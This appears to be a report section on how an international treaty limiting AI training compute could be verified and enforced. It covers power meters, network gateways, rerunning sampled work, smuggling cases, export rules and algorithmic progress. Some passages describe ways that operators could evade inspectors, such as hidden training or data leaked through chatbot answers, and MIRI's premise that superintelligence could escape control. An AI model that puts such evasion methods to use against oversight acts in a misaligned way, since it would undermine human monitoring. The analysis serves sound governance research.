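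The alarm also went off once during 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test was too short to give a reliable false-alarm rate, but if that rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would need a much lower rate or a way to combine readings from many chips. Even a correct alarm shows only that a chip has done something undeclared, which may be harmless.

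The reference recording is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making the recording, the alarm could later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the alarm on work they know is forbidden. His experiment used one small model with 168 million parameters, while a commercial data centre runs many large ones.

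A single meter for the whole site would be easier to install and protect than one on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter, which detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise in the study would force a developer to use roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result, and a day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of those runs. But the meter detects a regular cycle, which other work can also produce, and nobody has repeated the test at a real data centre.

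Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing was done, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power record could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. Several extra conditions, including letting inspectors rerun the declared work, cut it to about 6%.

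### Recording network traffic

A secretly trained model is of little use elsewhere unless someone can get it out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that would record all data passing in or out without revealing the data to inspectors.

The gateway would send inspectors only a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents, while the operator kept the data. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. If the inspectors later asked for a particular file, they could calculate its hash and compare it with the one they had received to confirm that the operator had not altered the file.

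Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Optical splitters in the gateway's fibre cables would give both sides a copy of the signal. The operator could check that only hashes reached the inspectors, and the inspectors could check that the operator had not changed them.

Messages also contain technical fields that an operator could use to smuggle out information. The gateway would overwrite these with random numbers that neither side could control. To generate each one, each side would pick a number and send the other a hash of it. After both hashes had been exchanged, the two sides would reveal their numbers and combine them.

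An operator could still hide information in the answers a chatbot sends to its users. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to move a one-terabyte AI model in less than three days. They assume the operator controls every answer and runs the site at full capacity. Making the answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage, because inspectors could then detect any change. The gateway also does not address secret work whose results stay inside the site. Its designers have not built a demonstration version, but they expect one to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team.

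### Rerunning a sample of the work

Shavit proposes collecting evidence from the chips' memory. At random moments, about once every ten days per chip in his example, the firmware would pause the chip's work, copy the part of the model it was holding and record the hash. The operator would also have to keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. To check a hash, inspectors would rerun the relevant part of the transcript and see whether it produced the same parameters. A model has so many parameters that a false transcript would be very unlikely to match by chance.

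The results may differ slightly even if the operator is honest, because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three digits gets two answers to the same sum:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

Chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, so their results can differ slightly, and these differences build up over a long run. Inspectors could allow for small differences, but a cheat could exploit that allowance. Inspectors could instead use identical hardware and software and process the data in identical batches. Cankaya and colleagues note that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes a leading model's results exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

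Rerunning the work on the inspectors' own computers would expose the operator's secrets, and the operator's computers might give false results. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that the rival states would build, guard and inspect together. A check would work like this:

1. The operator's data centre records hashes of its work as it runs.
2. The inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
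3. The operator sends the matching data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, rerun the work and apply the inspectors' tests, which the operator cannot see.
5. Both sides receive the result, such as "complies with the limit", but not the data.

The neutral site would need AI chips, which again raises the problem of who made them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that untrusted chips could do the rerun if gateways controlled everything that entered and left. Even so, Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, also lists an unsolved problem with the rerun itself, which is how to detect data and code designed to pass a partial check.

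### How many samples would be enough?

If inspectors choose at random, they can check a small fraction of the work and still have a good chance of catching a violation. Suppose 1% of an operator's records are false. One check has a 99% chance of missing them, and two checks have a 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, chance. In general:

```
chance of catching at least one  =  1 − (1 − p)^k

p  =  share of records that are false
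k  =  number of records checked

1 − 0.99^299  =  0.95
```

Inspectors therefore need 299 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects 1% of the records. This barely depends on the total number of records. The same formula applies to a count of chips, so if 1% of the declared chips were missing, looking for 299 serial numbers would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding out.

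The next table applies the formula to a month of work, assuming that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed and that every record covers an equal amount of computing.

| Data centre | Forbidden run (FLOP) | Share of the month's computing | Records to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 10^24 | 39% | 7 |
| 100,000 H100s | 10^25 | 3.9% | 76 |
| 100,000 H100s | 10^24 | 0.39% | 767 |
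| 100,000 H100s | 10^23 | 0.039% | 7,682 |

Large data centres need more checks because a run of a given size is a smaller part of their work. The opposite is true when searching for undeclared sites. The checks take little computing. If each record covered one hour of one chip's work, the largest site would produce 72 million records a month, but a single eight-chip server could rerun 767 of them in four days. In practice, rerunning part of a large training run might need many linked chips at once. The table also assumes that a check always recognises a false record. If it succeeded only half the time, inspectors would need about twice as many checks.

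Shavit made a similar estimate for the whole world. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and wanted a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. A lower limit would require more inspectors, and MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300.

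### When training looks like inference

These methods work best on ordinary training, in which every chip repeatedly helps to update the model. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, is harder to recognise because part of it is inference, with the model writing many attempts at a problem. A program or another model then scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good ones more likely.

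Suppose a model writes 16 attempts of equal length and the developer trains it only on the best one. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training about six:

```
writing 16 attempts      16 × 2  =  32
training on one attempt   1 × 6  =   6

share that is inference   32 ÷ 38  =  84%
```

Some chips might only write attempts, and a power sensor on those chips would never record a parameter update. They could even be in another building, since the attempts are only text. The chips need a new copy of the model from time to time, so a slow connection would hinder this arrangement but not prevent it. At one megabyte a second, sending the 16 GB of a model with 8 billion parameters would take about four and a half hours.

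Memory snapshots would provide better evidence, because the parameters on a chip serving a finished model stay the same from week to week, while those on a chip used for reinforcement learning keep changing. Inspectors would have to find out whether a change came from a forbidden run or an ordinary product update. The treaty would also have to specify whether the attempts count towards its training limit. If they did not, the developer in this example could use more than six times as much computing as the limit seemed to allow.

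### Confirming that chips are off

Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying what they are computing. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts. In a data centre using 100 megawatts, that is one part in 5,000 and could pass for normal variation, but a simple meter would detect it at a site that should be using almost no power. Inspectors would not need to distinguish training from inference or learn anything about the operator's models.

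Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching chips off as the fallback when other checks leave doubt. Inspectors would have any chips they still had doubts about switched off, and would monitor them to make sure they stayed off. If that was not enough, the operator could cut power to the whole site at a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even if every method of monitoring computation fails.

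Inspectors would still need cameras and seals to prevent anyone from moving the chips, and would have to look for batteries, generators and cables that bypassed the meter. The main drawback is that the operator would lose all the permitted work those chips could do. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that better monitoring would therefore make governments more willing to join an agreement, because they could keep more of their chips running.

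### Inspections at short notice

A state could also use a challenge inspection to demand a short-notice visit to a suspicious building that its rival had not declared. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members the right to demand an inspection of a site in another member state, but none of them used it in the treaty's first 25 years. Its inspection rules would be hard to adapt to AI. Up to five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry to the site. The inspected state may also cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, which would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection.

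With five days' warning of an inspection, a government could remove a thousand H100s, which fill only 125 servers. It would have more trouble hiding the power supply and cooling equipment, and 100,000 chips would be very hard to move in that time. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors faster access, or put guards and cameras at the exits as soon as a state demanded an inspection.

Such visits would be most sensitive at military sites. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other secret equipment so that inspectors can visit without seeing that equipment. They also call for research into data centres built into shipping containers, which a military could move to an undisclosed location while inspectors kept monitoring them.

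The inspectors' equipment could be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used electrical and magnetic signals to recover the design and parameters of neural networks. A sensor fast enough to recognise training might therefore also help a rival steal a model. A slow meter for the whole site would reveal less, and a neutral computer could analyse the readings from faster sensors and report only the alarms.

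### What is ready now?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made four assumptions that make the task harder:

- Developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do.
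- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover that work too.

They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where they expect verification to remain limited.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a narrower problem, the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It describes six methods, or "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

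| Layer | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | records of what each chip did | states may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | data passing between chips | the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other outside sensors | a check that declared work accounts for all the computing | needs trusted computers to rerun the work |
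| Whistleblowers | warnings from staff | depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | contradictions between accounts | people may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | evidence gathered without permission | other states cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think the last three could be ready soonest because they need little new technology. They expect that states could get around the first three until substantial research has been done.

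Scher and Thiergart, whose report first appeared in November 2024, are more hopeful about an agreement that has to start soon. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of development, but they argue that physical access can often replace them. If a state lets inspectors live beside its data centres, advanced sensors are less necessary. This depends on a degree of political will that they assume rather than predict.

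Time estimates also differ for devices outside the chip. Harack and colleagues think these might take as little as several months to design, build and install. Scher and Thiergart say that designing and testing one version of the guard processor described earlier would probably take less than two years, not counting installation. The work done in 2026 suggests that several months is too optimistic, because although sensors have worked well on single chips, the site-wide meter has only been simulated and the gateway has only been designed.

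Researchers also disagree about confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data encrypted while the chip works on them and can prove which program is running. Harack and colleagues think governments could use it quickly because many chips already have it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the feature does not yet work across the many GPUs that large training runs require. That claim may be out of date, because it comes from an earlier source, which also reported that Nvidia had suggested adding support in its next generation.

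The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same small group wrote much of the research. Scher and Miles Brundage helped write the Oxford report, and Brundage and Gabriel Kulp also worked on the six-layer paper. Baker, that paper's lead author, helped write both simulation and measurement papers with Kimpson.

Researchers differ over how far verification should rely on people. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and interviews as layers that could each verify compliance, but acknowledge that it is unclear how well they would work. Harack and colleagues consider staff too unreliable for an agreement to depend mainly on them. That caution seems right when a state can threaten its employees' families, though staff may be the best source available until the technical methods are ready.

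## What would enforcement and cooperation require?

A worldwide limit on AI chips would require the United States and China to accept limits on themselves, and several other states to stop supplying anyone who did not join. The two countries have agreed to talk about the risks of AI but have not agreed to limit chips or training. American export controls, the closest existing test of enforcement, have made it harder for China to get the best chips but have not prevented large-scale smuggling.

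### Which states would have to join?

The United States and China have the leading AI developers, so a halt by either one alone would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Other states matter because they make something that AI chips depend on or because they host many of the chips.

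| State | What it has | What could happen if it stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | the main chip designers, leading AI developers and largest chip owners | most of the world's AI chips would escape the limits |
| China | the closest rival developers and its own chip factories | it could take the lead and supply other states |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories and packaging plants | production of the best chips could continue |
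| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of EUV machines | other states could equip new factories |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, which make high-bandwidth memory | memory could reach factories that nobody inspects |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron and other makers of chipmaking tools | other states could equip new factories |
| Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and other hosts | large data centres with imported chips | developers could rent unmonitored chips there |

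The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote MIRI's draft agreement, argues in a LessWrong essay that not every country would need to join. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, it says, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. The argument is convincing for chips like the H100 but less so for older designs like the V100, which many more factories can make.

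### Reasons to join, cheat or stay out

A government's decision to comply depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. The table gives illustrative scores for the United States and China. The American score is listed first, and higher scores are better. The scores are based on the assumptions that a state that secretly builds a much stronger AI gains a large advantage and that the AI does what its builders want.

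| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **United States complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States scores one more point by cheating, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore cheat and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections can change the result. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability d, and that the race then resumes, which leaves the cheat with 1 point instead of 4:

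```
expected score from cheating  =  4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d  =  4 − 3d

4 − 3d  is less than 3  when  d is greater than 1/3
```

With these scores, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But if a government valued secret success at 10 points, the chance would have to exceed 78%. Detection must also come before the forbidden run is complete, which is difficult if 1,000 hidden H100s can finish one in 12 days.

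The payoffs in the table change for a government that expects superintelligence to kill its builders too, because cheating no longer brings a prize. If the government scored that disaster at −50, even a 10% chance of it would make the expected payoff from cheating negative, since 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−50) = −1.4. MIRI's case for cooperation relies on leaders coming to share this fear. Each would also have to believe that the other shared it, since a frightened government might still race if it expected its rival to build the system anyway.

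Smaller states have different reasons to hesitate to join. They would benefit from American and Chinese restraint whether they joined or not, and monitoring would cost them more relative to the size of their economies. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that companies outside the agreement could undercut companies inside it by avoiding compliance costs. AI researchers might also move to countries where their work was still legal, and a few experts could make a big difference to a small programme. Companies in member states would complain that they were losing customers and staff.

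### Pressure on states that stay out

MIRI's plan would first offer countries rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's monitored data centres for permitted work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for inspections. MIRI expects economic offers to persuade many of the countries that have many AI chips, because most of them depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

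States that refused to join the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would also ban imports of AI services developed in those states and restrict the supply of raw materials to their chip industries, and they could add wider sanctions and visa bans. Members would monitor their own data centres to stop outsiders from renting the chips they could not buy.

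The restrictions would apply to people as well as goods. Nobody from a member state could legally fund, teach or help with banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for other states to hire.

If a state still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks on the project, then to seizing or disabling the hardware. In extreme cases, it could destroy the hardware. These measures would apply to both members and non-members.

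A member could leave, but it would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. This is much stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a state leave after three months' notice. A government that had decided to race seems unlikely to help dismantle its own data centres, so in practice the rule would mainly give the other members a reason to act early.

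### Could enforcement start a war?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team offers the treatment of North Korea and Iran as an example of how to deal with states that pursue dangerous technology, but that approach has a mixed record. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The sanctions that followed have not stopped it from building more.

Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later enriched uranium close to weapons grade, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites. The sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not settle the dispute or prevent a war. Delay is useful to an agreement meant to buy time for safety research, but it is less reassuring if, as MIRI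 believes, one successful AI project anywhere could kill everyone.

Military force is a realistic threat only against weaker states. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each would have a veto on the council that runs the agreement. If one of them cheated, the other could impose sanctions, resume its own AI training or attack a nuclear power. Russia, India and Pakistan would be almost as dangerous to attack if they stayed out of the agreement.

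A government might also attack by mistake. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons, but they found no active programme. A few hundred AI chips in an office building would be harder to identify from abroad than a weapons factory. A government that expected an attack would also have reason to hide its chips, put them underground or hurry to finish its work.

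MIRI argues that the alternative to enforcement is more dangerous than nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that proposed geofencing, argues that states will threaten to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects whether or not they sign a treaty. If so, an agreement could make war less likely by providing inspections and warnings before anyone attacked. The case for bombing a data centre depends on how likely superintelligence is to be built soon and to escape control, so it is weak for anyone who doubts either.

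### How many chips do smugglers get through?

US export controls provide some evidence about enforcement because they have restricted AI chip sales to China, a determined buyer, for four years. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Scher and colleagues' range of 100,000 to 1 million covers a longer period. Both estimates are rough because the trade is hidden and has to be inferred from press reports, resale offers and court cases.

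Even at the middle estimate of 140,000 chips, a single cluster containing all of them would reach the training limit in MIRI's agreement in two hours if the chips were H100s running at half their peak speed.

Prosecutors have pursued only some of the illegal chip trade. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight H100s, that case would involve about 7,300 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit in 38 hours.

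### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. According to press reports summarised in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, and its largest customer is the Chinese company Alibaba. An investigation published in October 2025 alleged that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies breaking any law, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion.

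The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia argued that the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments.

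On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department finally added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the political pressure before this decision, including the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. The Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed their criminal investigation in November but announced no charges against Megaspeed at that time.

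The smuggling allegation remains unproven, but the delay is documented. More than a year passed between the inspection and the listing, even though the company was well known and investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records before the inspection. President Donald Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. A treaty could face the same problem, because governments may overlook violations when they want something else from the violator.

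### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent chips instead of smuggling them. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia without moving any of them to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

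The department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count together. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies.

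Under the rule, a supplier must obtain from a data centre that buys its chips the data centre's checks on who owns the companies renting them. If the data centre refuses, the government will presume that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. Suppliers also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for smuggling. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if the supplier reports them.

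The rule still has gaps. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that it does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips are not exports. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that systems used by online shops and social media companies are also exempt. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s in one data centre without triggering the limit. At half their peak speed, those chips would need 42 years to perform 10^27 FLOP but only about 15 days to perform 10^24. The limit makes sense if the aim is to prevent China from carrying out the largest training runs, but it would be far too high for MIRI's agreement.

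Lawyers also doubt that the department has the authority to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department previously supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one. The department now says a 2023 rule already banned much of this renting.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress may soon go further. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed the day before to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

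| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips |
| MATCH Act | restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by American and allied companies |
| Chip Security Act | require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips |

An earlier draft of the AI Overwatch Act would have made its ban permanent, according to Lau and colleagues. Negotiators also weakened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current version would require them to get American permission first.

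Of the three, the MATCH Act comes closest to a treaty's controls on production because it covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies, then apply the restrictions to foreign companies even if the talks failed. The Netherlands and Japan might accept this, but a treaty that needs their inspectors and intelligence services would have to treat them as partners.

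American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In January 2026 the government relaxed its rules on the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, and began to judge sales to China case by case. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If they were all as fast as the H200, they would provide about four-fifths as much computing power as Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners. Nvidia later stopped H200 sales to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China wanted to develop its own chips.

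### What one-sided controls can show

A mutual ban would work differently from these controls, which are meant to keep the United States ahead. China never agreed to the controls and has strong reasons to evade them. Its police do not help catch smugglers, and its companies can treat foreign chips as a business opportunity. Under a mutual ban, each government would promise to search its own territory and let the other's inspectors check, and in return its rival would give up the same kind of training.

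The controls may make a mutual ban harder to negotiate. Each new restriction gives China another reason to build a supply chain that the United States cannot influence, and a treaty would then have to cover that supply chain too. Trump similarly said in November that China would make its own chips if the United States refused to sell them.

Export controls are much better evidence about the part of MIRI's plan that deals with non-members. The coalition would be denying chips to states that had not agreed to go without them, and it should expect front companies, false paperwork and rented data centres. Unlike the United States, it would have China on its side and a register that tracked each new chip from the factory. But a state that wanted only 1,000 chips would need less than 1% of the 140,000 that smugglers may have moved in 2024.

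### Three earlier treaties

States have banned dangerous or harmful products before, with very different ways of checking compliance.

| Treaty | What it bans | How members check | Who broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | nuclear weapons for all members except five | inspectors measure nuclear material and visit declared sites | Iraq, Libya, North Korea and others |
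| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | chemical weapons for all members | declarations, factory inspections and supervised destruction | Syria |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | most production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer | national reports, trade licences and measurements of the air | Russia in the 1990s, factories in eastern China after 2010 |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest match, because it controls a scarce material that has peaceful uses. In the 1960s American officials feared that dozens of countries might soon have nuclear weapons, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined, but ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors checked declared material and had little power to look elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the International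 Atomic Energy Agency wrote stronger inspection rules, but states can choose whether to accept them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to every member and has produced more disarmament. In 2023 the United States finished destroying the last stockpile that any member had declared. Members may not sell the most dangerous chemicals to non-members, much as members of MIRI's proposed agreement would deny chips to non-members. But the convention's investigators found that Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and they could not stop the attacks.

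The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the three. Every UN member state has joined, and production of the main banned chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Its members restricted trade with non-members and created a fund that helps poorer countries switch to other chemicals, a mixture of penalties and rewards similar to MIRI's.

Scientists could also check compliance with the protocol by measuring gases in the atmosphere, which no government could easily block. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. AI chips leave no comparable trace in the air, and a six-year delay would be far too long for detecting a forbidden training run.

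All three treaties required less of the strongest states than a limit on AI would. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their bombs. Chemical weapons added little to the strength of countries that already had nuclear weapons, and manufacturers could replace the ozone-damaging chemicals at a tolerable cost. MIRI's agreement would require the two leading AI powers to stop developing a technology that both consider vital to their future wealth and military strength. The United States and the Soviet Union showed that rivals can sometimes agree to limit important weapons, but they did so after each had built enough to destroy the other.

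### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could help them discuss an accident or a suspicious event, but it does not restrict what either country builds.

Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. This extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent added that the new agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

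Trump also announced that he and Xi would develop "joint guardrails" for AI, a notable change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win. But he did not say what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would begin, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

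Neither government has announced a limit on training, a register of chips or a plan for inspections, and their dispute over chips has continued. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the American rule on rented computing came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths and other minerals that the electronics industry needs.

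The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and that is a more urgent subject for them than a treaty on AI chips.

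## How long would hardware limits work as AI needs less computing?

A fixed limit on hardware would probably become too loose within several years, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing. Researchers disagree widely about the speed of this algorithmic progress, and a ban on large training runs would slow it by an unknown amount. MIRI would therefore restrict research as well as chips.

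### A limit that loosens every year

Suppose the computing needed for a certain capability falls by the same factor, r, each year. After t years it is:

```
C(t)  =  C(0) / r^t

C(0)  =  computing needed today
```

Under MIRI's draft, 16 unmonitored H100s would need two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. If that much computing produces a certain model today, the same chips could produce an equally capable one three years later in:

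```
r = 3:   730 days ÷ 3^3  =  730 ÷ 27   =  27 days
r = 6:   730 days ÷ 6^3  =  730 ÷ 216  =  3.4 days
```

The owner would not have bought any new chips. The hardware needed for a given amount of computing also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. A limit stated in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips but not for better algorithms.

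MIRI's low limits leave a safety margin, so a run of 10^24 FLOP is not necessarily dangerous. If a dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP today, about twice what Grok 4 took, the time until 10^24 was enough would be:

```
t  =  ln(10^27 ÷ 10^24) ÷ ln(r)  =  6.9 ÷ ln(r)

r = 3:   6.3 years
r = 6:   3.9 years
```

### Estimates of the yearly factor

The usual estimate, a factor of about 3 a year, comes from an Epoch AI study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers pre-training, the main stage of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. With updated data the interval is much wider, from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64 a year.

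Newer estimates are mostly higher, partly because they include some gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score and assumes that the score rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

```
capability  =  k × ln(training FLOP) + b

r  =  e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)  =  e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)  =  5.9
```

Here k is the benefit of extra computing and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k is weak because it comes from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. One Llama generation gives an r of 4, and another gives 20. With statistical error included, r could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

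Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several levels on an index of test scores, he plotted the models that had reached that level with record-low training compute. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of 57. Taking other research into account, his overall guess was a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

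The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000, which suggests the method is unreliable. In one case, Grok 3 was the first model to reach a level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computing. Scher acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve that much in a week. When he removed Grok 3 and another model that used a lot of computing, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16.

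Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who helped write the *Rosetta Stone* paper, told Scher that such scattered results were unreliable but agreed that 3 was too low for developers who are catching up. He predicted that the computing needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, not far from Scher's 20-fold.

Catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on text written by the leader's model, while the leader has no stronger model to copy.

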